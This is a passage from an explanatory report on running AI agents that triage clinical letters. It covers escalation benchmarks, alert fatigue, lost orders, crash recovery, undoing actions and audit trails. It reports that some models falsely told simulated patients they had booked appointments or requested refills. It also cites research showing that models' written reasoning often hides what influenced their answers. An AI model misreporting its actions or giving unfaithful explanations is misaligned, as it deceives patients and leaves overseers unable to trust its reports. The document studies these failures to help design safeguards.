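The study used 80 of its 400 episodes for tuning and 320 for testing. The right action could differ between versions of the same request. For example, when a patient asked for more of a thyroid drug, the model was supposed to complete the request if it raised no problems, ask for the dose if it was missing, and hand the case to staff if a later message reported palpitations, tremor and weight loss.

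The researchers tested five open-weight models with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One prompt only listed the possible actions. Another told the model to look for missing, outdated and conflicting information and for danger signs, and that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones. The table gives the results for this more cautious prompt, and its last column shows the results when a rule-based program could override the model.

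| Model | Correct on clean episodes | Correct on conflicting episodes | Required escalations missed | Missed with the rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 0% | 97% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 41% | 90% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 84% | 48% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 12% | 46% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 78% | 32% | 24% |

The largest model was right on 97% of clean episodes but missed 32 of the 100 required escalations. When escalation was required, Llama-3.2-3B asked for clarification 70% of the time, and Qwen3-1.7B went ahead with the task 91% of the time. In one episode, a patient disclosed suicidal thoughts after a visit, but Qwen3-1.7B drafted a note recording improvement, with a stated confidence of 90%.

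The cautious prompt helped some models but made one worse. Gemma-3-4B missed 36% of required escalations with the plain prompt and 48% with the cautious one, because it more often asked for clarification instead of escalating.

The models' stated confidence was of little use for telling right decisions from wrong ones. It averaged 83% to 95% and barely differed between the two. When a right decision was paired with a wrong one, the right one had the higher confidence in 48% to 77% of pairs, depending on the model, where chance would give 50%. Zheng and colleagues also tuned a rule that used confidence alone to override the model, but the best version they found changed none of the models' decisions. The practice group therefore couldn't use a model's stated confidence to work out *p*.

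The rule-based program searches each episode for phrases that suggest conflict, missing information or danger. It gives each phrase a weight, adds a score for low confidence, and escalates if the total is high enough. With the program, the models missed 12% to 24% of required escalations and escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that didn't require it. The program performed as well or better without the confidence score, so its usefulness came from the phrase searches.

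But the program depended on exact wording. The researchers rewrote 30 of its trigger phrases, for example replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea". It recognised all 30 originals and none of the rewrites. It also raised false alarms. A search for a numb arm matched "pharmacy, lot number", because "pharmacy" contains "arm" and "number" contains "numb". A different program that compares meanings recognised nine of the ten rewritten danger signs but only three of the ten rewritten phrases for missing information. The researchers did not test how many false alarms it would raise.

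A single author decided which action was right in every episode, and no clinician checked those decisions, so the scores measure agreement with one person's policy. Someone who knew the scenarios wrote the search phrases, which makes the program look better than it would on unfamiliar text. When the researchers left out test episodes with more than one acceptable action, the program no longer improved the largest model's score. They tested no frontier model, so a hospital can infer little from the miss rates about how the strongest systems would perform.

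### Stronger models and routine requests

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on larger models. It tested ten, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as assistants to simulated primary care patients. Each model handled the same 1,200 cases, with access to the patient's record and 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. Two language models graded the conversations on a five-point scale, with three as the pass mark. The triage grade depended on whether the assistant asked relevant questions, assessed the symptoms and recommended a suitable level of care.

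Claude Opus 4.8 passed on triage in 88% of conversations, GPT-5.5 in 76%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36% and the two weakest models in 32%. Even the weaker models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. The models did worse when patients with complicated health problems asked for something routine. For example, a patient asking to change pharmacy might take several drugs, have worsening symptoms and have a record of suicidal thoughts. A few clinical questions would be appropriate, but the models often processed such requests without asking any.

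These pass rates don't measure how often the models missed an escalation, because an assistant could fail for asking too few questions even if the patient got the right care. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graded the conversations and were also among the models tested. In a sample that clinicians also scored, the graders' triage scores averaged about half a point lower than the clinicians', so clinicians might have passed more conversations.

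Vatanparvar and colleagues at Amazon added clinical screening rules to an agent's instructions. This raised its pass rates to nearly 99% on every measure, although the same team wrote both the rules and the test.

An agent that reads letters can check the patient's record, though it can't question the patient. A letter asking the practice group to continue a tablet that raises potassium looks routine unless the reader knows that the patient's last potassium result was high. The group could require the agent to fetch recent blood results before it files any letter that mentions a drug.

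### What escalations cost in staff time

The practice group could make its agent more cautious, raising sensitivity from 95% to 99% but lowering specificity from 95% to 85%. The table is based on an assumed three minutes of staff time per escalation.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Escalations a day | Urgent documents among them | Urgent documents missed | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
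| 95% | 95% | 68 | 19 | One a day | 3.4 hours |
| 99% | 85% | 167 | About 20 | One every five days | 8.3 hours |

With the cautious setting, the agent finds four more urgent documents every five days but makes 98 more unnecessary escalations every day. That is about 120 unnecessary escalations, or six hours of staff time, for each additional urgent document. By the threshold rule, the change is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 120 times as harmful as an unnecessary escalation. The group might well think that missing a letter about a dangerous potassium level is that harmful.

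The calculation changes if staff can't keep up. At three minutes per escalation, one person working for eight hours without a break can handle 160. If 167 arrive each day, the backlog grows by about seven a day and reaches roughly 200 after a month. An urgent letter would then wait more than a day if that person took escalations in order of arrival. When staff are already at capacity, an unnecessary escalation takes three minutes of their time and also delays the urgent ones behind it.

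People who receive many warnings that need no action may start to dismiss the ones that do, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the practice group, staff receive 68 escalations a day at the first setting, of which 28% are urgent, and 167 at the more cautious setting, of which 12% are urgent. If staff act on every urgent document at the first setting but overlook one in 25 at the cautious one, the cautious setting loses its whole advantage.

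### Interrupting only for serious warnings

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tried to avoid alert fatigue in its tool AI Consult. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The tool then shows a green tick if there is no concern, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician may ignore the yellow bell but must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing.

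Early in testing, gaps in patients' histories triggered more red warnings than the clinics could act on, so Penda raised the threshold for issuing them. Because of a fault, acknowledging one warning could also trigger another check, leaving clinicians in a loop of pop-ups.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits at 15 of Penda's clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic from January to April 2025. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

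Early in the rollout, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same share as among clinicians without the tool, for whom it ran in shadow mode. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Possible reasons for the early results include fatigue, the tool's often slow responses, and some clinicians writing up visits after the patient had gone to collect the drugs.

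Red warnings were also common. Even at the end of the study, about 35% of visits by clinicians with the tool had a red warning the first time some part of the record was checked. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. A stricter threshold for red would have interrupted clinicians less but left more errors without a pop-up.

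*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the same tool, with 9,347 patients analysed. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favoured the tool but was not statistically significant. Better decisions on paper therefore did not clearly lead to better short-term outcomes.

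An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 28% of cases. The results show that clinicians often don't follow good advice, but neither study tested whether more frequent warnings made them less likely to respond.

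The practice group could use similar levels. The agent could have someone telephone the duty doctor about the documents most likely to be urgent, and it could put its other escalations on a list for the same day. The doctor would be interrupted less often, but staff would still need 3.4 hours to work through all the escalations.

### Orders that reached nobody

An agent's escalation of a letter is not complete until someone accepts the task, because nobody is dealing with the letter before then. At Penda, by contrast, a clinician was already looking after the patient when a red warning appeared. A success message shows only that the software has stored the task. Some of the weaker models that Vatanparvar and colleagues tested even told patients that they had made bookings or requested refills when they had not used the tool.

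Thousands of orders disappeared in this way at a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), an investigation by the VA's Office of Inspector General, describes what went wrong.

In October 2020, the hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the VA to use a new EHR from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. Clinicians who ordered a scan, a test or an appointment had to choose a location from a list, which included locations that the software could not match to that type of order. If a clinician chose one of these, the software accepted the order but sent it to an "unknown queue" that hospital staff could not see. The department that should have carried out the order never received it, and the clinician got no alert.

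More than 11,000 orders went into the queue between October 2020 and June 2021. About 77% were for radiology, and the others included follow-up appointments, heart tracings and referrals. Staff learned of the problem because patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported missing orders four days after the system went live, and the next day Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000. Until March 2022, VA staff could not list the queue's contents, so a Cerner employee had to send them a daily report. VA staff then cancelled and re-entered each order by hand.

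VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and identified 149 cases of harm, of which they classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist had ordered a four-week follow-up appointment for a homeless veteran at risk of suicide, but nobody booked it. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line from a park and described a plan to use a razor. The veteran was taken to a hospital by emergency services and admitted to its mental health unit. Another patient, with uncontrolled diabetes, waited 14 months for an appointment. The inspectors relied on the VA's data without checking them independently.

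Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added an alert for clinicians in February 2022, but orders continued to reach the queue. On 23 June 2022, the official in charge of the new system told the inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had found 522 orders in the queue that morning, across six medical centres.

The VA's deputy secretary accepted both of the report's recommendations but disputed much of its account, arguing that human error was the main reason orders went unfilled and that the radiology orders should not have counted as unfilled. The inspectors replied that staff still had to deal with every radiology order. They also pointed out that the VA's older system alerts the clinician to an invalid order and won't accept it. In the new system, clinicians could choose the wrong location, and the design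 kept them from finding out that they had.

The unknown queue did not involve AI, but an agent's escalations could be lost in much the same way. If a doctor left the practice group and her inbox stayed open, the agent could keep sending her tasks, and its log would record each one as escalated.

### What a completed handover needs

The VA case suggests four requirements for the practice group, although a single case can't show how much each would help.

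Every task the agent hands to staff needs a named person responsible for it. If the agent sends tasks to an inbox that eight doctors share, each may assume that another has dealt with them. The agent could instead check the rota and send each task to the doctor on duty. She would accept it by recording what she intends to do, or pass it to a colleague who accepts it. Opening the task should not count as acceptance, since Penda's clinicians had to acknowledge every red warning and still left many unresolved. Even after accepting a task, a doctor may not review the case carefully.

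Each escalation also needs a deadline for acceptance that leaves enough time for treatment. For the potassium letter, the group might allow 30 minutes. The psychiatrist in Spokane had specified four weeks, but no one got a warning when that time passed without an appointment. A separate program should track the deadlines so that they still apply if the agent stops working. At the end of each day, the same program can compare the number of escalations sent with the number accepted.

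If the first recipient doesn't accept a task by the deadline, it should go to a second. Suppose the duty doctor fails to accept one task in 20 on time. With 19 urgent escalations a day, about one a day would go unanswered. If a second person also missed one in 20, independently of the first, that would fall to about one every three weeks. But if both messages went through the same inbox, one fault could block both, so the second should use another route, such as a telephone call.

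Finally, an agent that runs at night needs someone to receive its escalations at night. If the practices are closed at weekends, a letter that arrives at seven on Friday evening will wait 61 hours for a doctor who starts at eight on Monday. If a quarter of the documents arrive outside working hours, that will include about five urgent ones a day. The group could pay a doctor to be on call or arrange for an out-of-hours service to take these cases. Otherwise, running the agent overnight will shorten the morning's queue, but urgent patients will still wait for treatment until the practices open.

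## How to stop, resume and repair the work

After a fault, the practice group has to restore the service, the data and the patients' care. Restoring the service means getting documents processed again, by the agent or by people. Restoring the data means correcting what the agent wrote, in the group's records and wherever others have copied it. Restoring care means finding patients who waited too long or had the wrong treatment, and putting that right as far as possible. An engineer might restart the agent in ten minutes, but correcting its wrong codes could take weeks. A woman whose potassium letter was filed without action on Monday still needs a blood test today.

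### Restarting the agent

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state from which it can resume. If the group's agent saves one after each letter, a crash interrupts work on only one letter. The checkpoint has to match the patient records as well as the agent's notes. Otherwise, the notes may list a letter as unprocessed when its codes are already in the record.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that, each time a model makes a decision, saves the text the model is working from and the files it has changed. An agent that stops making progress can pick an earlier checkpoint. The system then restores the text and the files together, and adds a short summary of the failed attempt so that the agent can try something else.

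The researchers tested the rewinding system on 82 engineering tasks. Agents that carried on after a failure completed 62.2% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. With both models, agents that rewound succeeded more often than agents that carried on, started again with notes, or had another model review each action. But after each failed attempt, the agent received a message identifying the requirement it had not met, and an agent that misfiles a letter gets no such message. The system also restores only files in the agent's own workspace and can't take back a request to another computer system, such as an order to a laboratory.

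Some faults, such as a dropped connection, pass without any repair. A program can repeat the failed call after a short wait, and again after a longer one. If each attempt has an independent one-in-20 chance of failing for such reasons, three attempts in a row will fail about once in 8,000 calls. Retrying won't help if the record system is down or the request is invalid, and retrying calls for hundreds of documents at once can slow a recovering system. The program therefore needs a maximum number of attempts.

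A circuit breaker is a rule that stops the agent automatically after repeated faults. The group might set it to stop the agent after five failed documents in a row. The program would then try a single document occasionally and resume normal work once one succeeded. If the breaker counted only error messages, it would not have stopped the agent on the Sunday when the scanner delivered blank pages, because every job finished without an error. The breaker should therefore also respond to monitoring signals, such as a sudden fall in the amount of text per document.

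A breaker can limit an agent without stopping it completely. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer for tasks such as referrals and hospital discharges, which can reduce what an agent may do alone when its results get worse. The group's agent could similarly keep suggesting codes while people did the filing. Wu and colleagues have run examples on stored hospital records, not in live care, and they don't claim that the design improves safety or saves work.

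### Handing the work back to staff

If the agent stops for a day, staff have to read 1,000 documents, which takes 33 hours at two minutes each. Suppose the group cut its clerical team after the agent arrived and now has two people who each work seven hours a day. They can read 420 documents. If they take them in order of arrival, the 580 left over will include about 12 urgent ones. After three days, about 1,740 will be waiting.

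The group can reduce the danger by first judging which documents are urgent and leaving the coding for later. If each judgment takes 40 seconds, two people can sort all 1,000 documents in about five and a half hours each. They need written criteria and regular practice. The group could switch the agent off for one morning a month to check whether staff can still do the job.

Staff need a different plan if the EHR itself is down, because they can't look up medication lists or blood results either. They would have to judge each letter on its own and keep it to enter later.

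When the agent restarts after a full day's outage, it would process the old and new documents together and produce about 136 escalations instead of 68. At three minutes each, these would take staff 6.8 hours. Staff should see the most dangerous cases first, and the agent shouldn't re-escalate cases they handled during the outage.

### A crash between sending and recording

Restarting an agent can cause errors. Suppose the group has also allowed its agent to order repeat blood tests. After reading the letter from the heart clinic, the agent orders a potassium test, and the laboratory's system accepts the order. The agent then crashes before recording that it sent the order. The last checkpoint still lists the order as not yet sent, so the agent could send it again when it restarts.

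If an agent crashes after ordering a blood test but before recording the order in its checkpoint, simply retrying sends the order again, and the patient may have two blood tests. With a drug order, the same fault could produce two prescriptions. Skipping the order isn't safe either, because the agent may have crashed just before sending it, and the checkpoint would look the same in both cases.

An idempotent action avoids this problem, because it has the same effect whether the agent carries it out once or several times. Marking a letter as urgent is naturally idempotent, since a letter marked twice is still just urgent. Adding an order isn't, but software can make it so:

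1. Before sending the order, the agent's software gives it a unique reference and stores the reference with the order.
2. The laboratory's system keeps a list of the references it has accepted.
3. After a crash, the software sends the stored order again with the same reference.
4. If the reference is already on the list, the laboratory's system returns its original reply and creates nothing new.

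The patient then gets one test, whether or not the first attempt arrived. FHIR has a similar safeguard that lets a program create an item on a server only if no matching one exists, though not every server supports it.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt did not take effect, the action is idempotent, or the receiving system removes duplicates. The group could check the laboratory's list of orders for such evidence before each retry, but an order still in transit might not appear there.

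### Retries that are worded differently

Removing duplicates by reference works only if the retry carries the same reference as the original. Conventional software can easily ensure this, but a language model that resumes from a checkpoint may write the request again with a different reference.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with a simulated bank. In their example, an agent sends Bob $500 with a random reference, then crashes. It resumes from a checkpoint made before the transfer and sends the money again with a different reference. The bank treats the second request as a new payment, so Bob receives $1,000. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that didn't.

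The experiment was small and used a single model, Qwen3-32B, but the cause is not specific to that model. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output even at the setting meant to make it most predictable. The researchers also looked at 12 widely used frameworks for building agents. None guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once, and users had reported problems such as repeated tool calls and emails sent twice.

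In the practice group, the agent might first order "potassium, repeat within 24 hours" and, after a crash, order "urgent kidney function and electrolytes". Both would measure potassium, but a program that compared the wording would not detect the duplicate. The safest remedy is to store the exact request before sending it and, after a crash, resend the stored copy without calling the model again. Each request needs its own reference, because if the letter's number were used and the letter asked for two tests, the laboratory's system would discard the second as a duplicate.

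Zheng and colleagues suggest that, after a restart, a second language model could compare each new request with the stored ones. If the new request amounted to the same action, the agent would get the original reply and the action wouldn't be repeated. If it differed in substance, for example by naming another recipient, the system would block it until the agent explicitly started a separate branch of work. They haven't built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes.

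### What can be undone

A retry completes an action that the agent should have taken. If the agent should not have acted, the repair depends on whether anyone can undo what it did.

| Kind of action | Example | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Drafting a reply | Delete the draft | Nothing, if nobody has used it |
| Compensable | Booking an appointment | Cancel it and tell the patient | A wasted slot, or a day taken off work |
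| Irreversible | Giving a dose of a drug | Impossible, so staff monitor and treat the patient | The effects of the drug |

Compensating for an action means taking another that offsets it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that this is not always possible, since nobody can unsend an email. It is also harder when several agents act at once. Suppose the group's agent books an unnecessary appointment, and a second agent then cancels the patient's routine check-up as a duplicate. If the first agent later cancels its own booking, the patient has no appointment.

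Reversing an action in the software doesn't always reverse its effect on the patient. Staff can remove a wrongly filed letter with a few clicks, but that doesn't undo the three days the patient spent taking the wrong tablet. An undo button is therefore not enough reason for the group to treat auto-filing as low-risk.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting agents into four levels of risk, partly by whether people can recover from the harm. It puts healthcare in the top level, for irreversible harm, and scheduling two levels below. Nobody has validated the scheme, and it doesn't settle how to classify an agent that schedules heart scans. The group would do better to sort individual actions. It could let the agent write drafts freely, require a tested way to cancel each booking, and require sign-off for every drug order. Wu and colleagues' design similarly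 attaches a rollback plan to each approved action and leaves high-risk orders as drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

### How well agents undo their own work

Language models do not reliably work out how to undo a chain of actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of this job to an ordinary program. The program logs every tool call before the call runs and pairs it with an opposite, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". When a call fails, the program retries it if the fault looks temporary, then tries an alternative tool. If neither works, the program undoes the earlier actions, starting with those that depend on others.

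The researchers tested the program with Gemini 2.5 Flash on simulated customer service tasks. An agent succeeded if it completed a task or properly declined it. The program raised the success rate from 82% to 97% on airline tasks, from 90% to 100% on retail tasks and from 45% to 99% on telecoms tasks.

Undoing a longer chain was harder. In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. Agents without the program failed in all three runs. With the program, the agent left no stray bookings in two of three. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash was replaced with the stronger GPT-5.4, the agent failed all three times. Three runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that a better model doesn't guarantee a clean recovery. The lead author works for a software company, WSO2.

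An agent's attempts to undo its work also need limits. Perera and colleagues compared their program with SagaLLM, a system that plans its recovery in advance. They first rebuilt part of SagaLLM because its published code didn't run. In one test with its limits removed, SagaLLM replanned ten times and took about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. In a hospital's appointment system, a similar failure could send thousands of cancellation messages to patients.

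Perera and colleagues' program also treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no way to undo the tool's action. This weakness would matter more in healthcare than in travel. For patient records, it is safer to treat an action with no known way to undo it as irreversible and require sign-off.

These experiments concerned flights, shops, phone contracts and engineering, so their success rates don't show how often an agent could undo its work on patient records. Few systems offer a way to undo actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep their memory and state between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

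### Correcting a record without erasing it

Staff who find a false diabetes code should mark it as wrong and keep it visible, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who made the correction. FHIR has a status for this, "entered in error". A doctor may already have ordered blood tests or changed a prescription because of the code. If staff deleted it, nobody reading the record later could tell why she did so, or work out which other decisions relied on it.

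Software also has to check whether an entry is marked as cancelled. An agent that searches the record for the word "diabetes" may still find the cancelled entry and count it as evidence. It may also reread the original letter, make the same mistake and restore the code. The group can reduce this risk by linking the correction to the letter and instructing the agent not to change corrected entries unless a new source appears.

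The correction must then reach every organisation that copied the code. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each action the agent takes outside the system to the records that justified it. If one of those records proves wrong, staff can list the actions to correct. For the false diabetes code, these might involve the referral letter, the hospital's copy and the screening service.

The order of the corrections also matters. Perera and colleagues' program undoes the latest actions first, which suits a chain of bookings. Copied data may need the opposite order. If the screening service removed the man while the code was still in his practice's record, the next monthly extract would include him again. The practice has to correct its own record first and then confirm the change with each recipient, because sending a correction doesn't complete the repair.

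### The breast screening error of 2018

A look-back is a search for every patient affected by a known fault. England carried out a very large one in 2018, and it went wrong because officials misunderstood the fault.

On 2 May 2018 the health secretary told Parliament that a computer failure had left an estimated 450,000 women without their final invitation to breast screening since 2009, and that between 135 and 270 women might have had their lives shortened. Two days later, Cancer Research UK complained in *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) that people were already reporting this estimate as fact before an inquiry had begun.

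The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that the screening software had broadly worked as its designers intended. Since the late 1980s, screening units had invited women every three years according to their year of birth, and stopped after the year in which they turned 70. A woman might therefore receive her last invitation at 67. In November 2013, a new specification for the service stated that women should be offered screening within 36 months of their previous screening "until they reach the age of 71". The reviewers believed this wording was a mistake. Nobody changed the software to match it or told the units to work differently.

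In late 2017, Public Health England, which oversaw screening, noticed that some women aged 69 were dropping out of the programme too early. Software for a research trial had caused a real fault, but it affected few women. While investigating it, officials compared the whole programme with the 2013 specification, and tens of thousands more women appeared to have missed an invitation. The officials also applied the specification to women due for screening as early as 2009, four years before it existed.

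| Number of women | What the number represents |
|---|---|
| 450,000 | The estimate announced in May, which included women who had moved or died |
| About 196,000 | Women whom Public Health England contacted |
| About 122,000 | Women still on the list after the agency removed 74,000 whom it had included by mistake |
| About 5,000 | Women who should have had another invitation under the long-standing practice |

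The 5,000 had missed out mainly because of data-entry mistakes in two awkward systems and delays between screening rounds. Of the other 117,000 on the final list, the reviewers thought about 55,000 had been due for screening too early for the 2013 specification to apply. Adding the 74,000 gives about 129,000 women, or 65% of those contacted, whom the agency had wrongly told they might have missed a screening. If the specification never changed the policy, the share is about 97%.

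The agency had received warnings. The trial's researchers told officials that their software matched the way the programme worked, and one of the agency's specialists explained that invitations went by year of birth. Officials relied instead on advice from lawyers who hadn't been given all the facts.

Poor communication made the work harder. The agency declared an incident in January, but NHS Digital, which supplied the data, did not join the group coordinating the response until April. Screening units learned of the problem on the day of the public announcement and then had to wait for lists of the women to invite, in some cases for more than two weeks. After the announcement, staff worked quickly. The agency had contacted all 196,000 women by 18 May, and units ran extra clinics in the evenings and at weekends. In its response to the *Independent Breast Screening Review*, the UK government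 accepted all the recommendations, which included involving the people who run the software and warning the units as early as possible.

### A look-back over 3,500 documents

The practice group has a smaller problem but much less time. A faulty update to its agent takes effect on Monday at 02:00. On Thursday at 14:00, a hospital clinic calls to ask why nobody has acted on its letter. In those 84 hours, the agent has processed about 3,500 documents, about 70 of them urgent.

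Suppose the update cut the agent's sensitivity from 95% to 50% and left its specificity at 95%. The agent has escalated 35 urgent documents and filed the other 35. Its total escalations have fallen from about 68 a day to about 59, which is within the control limits of 43 and 93, so the daily count has raised no alarm.

The group's first job is containment, or preventing further harm. It stops all auto-filing and holds back any data due to go to other organisations. It keeps the agent's logs and memory for the investigation. Engineers reinstall the previous version and test it on the 200 old letters known to be urgent. Staff read the new post, which arrives at about 42 documents an hour, until the engineers are satisfied that the previous version misses only about ten of those letters.

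Reinstalling the old version doesn't fix the entries the faulty one wrote, and the old version would read them and treat them as correct. The group therefore needs to mark every code and reminder from the 84 hours as unverified.

Next, staff identify who was affected. They can list the documents quickly if the audit trail records which version of the agent handled each one. But the fault may have begun before the update. If a sample of Sunday's filed documents includes several urgent ones, the list will have to start earlier. Staff also need to look for later work based on the wrong entries, such as a referral letter that repeats a false diagnosis. The breast screening case suggests asking the people who use and maintain the system whether the suspected fault makes sense before anyone announces how many patients were affected.

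### Finding the urgent cases first

The agent has filed about 3,293 of the 3,500 documents without anyone reading them. Reading those 3,293 at two minutes each would take about 110 hours, and the 35 patients whose letters were urgent have already waited an average of 42 hours.

The restored version can help by rereading the filed documents in shadow mode. At its usual sensitivity and specificity, it would flag about 33 of the 35 urgent documents and 163 of the others. Four people could read those 196 in less than two hours. They should start with the most dangerous findings, such as a high potassium level, rather than the oldest letters.

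The real result might be slightly worse. Over 84 hours, the old version would have missed three or four urgent documents anyway. If the faulty version missed those too, the second reading will miss them again, leaving three or four in the file instead of two.

Finding them would mean reading nearly 3,100 more documents, which would take about 103 hours. The group already accepts about one missed urgent document a day when the agent works normally, so it may decide a complete check isn't worthwhile. It could read only the documents that mention a changed drug or an abnormal result, plus a random sample of the rest to test the estimate. If the sample contained more than the occasional urgent document, the group would have to read everything.

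Wrong codes need a separate check, because they may also occur in the 207 documents that staff have already seen. If the update put a wrong code on 4% of documents, about 140 are affected. The old version can code the documents again, and staff can review those where the two sets of codes differ. A missing drug allergy can't wait, but most other corrections can be made after staff have attended to the urgent patients.

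### Telling patients and restoring their care

A clinician should telephone the 35 patients with urgent letters as soon as staff find their documents, even if the group does not yet understand the whole fault. The group has more reason to wait before making a mass announcement, because a mistake in it would reach thousands of people. If the group wrote to everyone with a document from those days, only about 1% of the documents concerned would be urgent ones that the agent missed.

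The group should also tell patients whose wrong codes reached another organisation, since they may receive an unexpected invitation or a question from an insurer. The message should explain what happened, what the group has corrected and whom to call. Reception staff need the same information before the messages go out. In 2018, screening units had to answer anxious callers before receiving the facts, and the national helpline sometimes gave wrong advice.

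The group should also check each patient's current record before sending anything. In a survey for the breast screening review, 71% of the women who had received a letter thought it communicated the information well, though the respondents were not a representative sample. But the same standard letter went to women who already had breast cancer, and some told researchers in interviews that they found it careless and upsetting.

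Finally, a clinician has to work out what each patient needs now, which may differ from the request in the letter. On Monday, the woman with high potassium needed to stop a tablet and repeat a blood test. By Thursday, she has taken the tablet for three more days, and the doctor who calls must ask about symptoms and decide whether she should go straight to hospital.

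## What an audit trail must contain

To find the patients affected by the faulty update, the practice group had to know which version of its agent had handled each document. An audit trail is the stored record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the agent saw, did and was permitted to do. The group could test its own trail by picking a letter from several months ago and asking someone who has never worked with the agent to answer these questions from the trail alone:

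- What information did the agent have when it acted?
- Which version of the agent acted?
- On whose authority did it act?
- What did it do?
- Who, if anyone, accepted the result?

By the time someone reviews what an agent did, the patient's record will have changed, the organization running the agent may have replaced it, and nobody will remember a particular letter it handled. The audit trail therefore has to include details that seemed trivial when the agent acted.

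### Four kinds of record

People use the word "log" for several kinds of record. The table's example is the heart clinic's letter about high potassium, which the agent wrongly filed as routine.

| Record | What it contains | Example for the letter | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | Who opened or changed which record, and when | The agent opened the medication list at 09:14 | What the agent decided |
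| Data provenance | Where a piece of data came from and what changed it | A code in the record came from scan 88213 | Actions the agent didn't take |
| Decision record | The inputs, rules and outcome of one decision | Version 3.2 classed the letter as routine under filing policy 7 | Whether the decision was right |
| Written reasoning | The model's own text about its decision | "Potassium normal, no action needed" | What actually caused the decision |

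The access log would look the same if the agent had filed the letter correctly. Provenance would help staff trace a wrong code back to the letter, but the main fault here is a missing task, which has no provenance. Only the decision record links the agent's inputs to its choice to file the letter.

### Why the model's explanation is not enough

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to store and reads much like a clinician's notes, but it is also model output and may not describe the calculation that led to the decision. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) recommends audit trails that document an agent's "reasoning path", alongside mandatory clinical review of diagnoses.

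In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

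A model's citations don't prove its claims. Ye and colleagues describe audits in which medical models often cited papers that were only loosely relevant or didn't fully support what the models claimed.

An experiment gives better evidence of what caused an error than the model's written reasoning does. Suppose the scanning software misread the potassium value of 6.9 as 4.9. Investigators could run the same version of the agent 20 times on the misread text and 20 times on the corrected text. If it classed the letter as routine 19 times with 4.9 and only once with 6.9, the misreading very probably caused the error. They can do this only if the group has kept the exact inputs and the company that supplies the model still offers that version. The written reasoning is still worth keeping as a source of ideas to test, as long as it is labelled in the trail as the model's output.

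### A record of one misfiled letter

FHIR, the standard for exchanging health records, has two types of entry that could hold most of an audit trail. *Resource AuditEvent*, part of the FHIR specification from the standards body HL7, describes an AuditEvent as a record of who did what, where, when and why. A Provenance entry describes how data reached its current state. When the agent opens a medication list, its software should create an AuditEvent, but it needs to create a Provenance entry only if the agent creates or changes something.

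This invented record covers the letter with the misread potassium value.

| Field | Sample entry | Place in FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Acted Tuesday 09:14:05, logged 09:14:06 | AuditEvent: occurred, recorded |
| Patient | Record 20418 | AuditEvent: patient |
| Document | Scan 88213, version 1 | AuditEvent and Provenance: entity |
| Text taken from the scan | "Potassium 4.9" | Provenance: entity |
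| Other data read | Medication list, version 14; blood results up to Monday | AuditEvent: entity |
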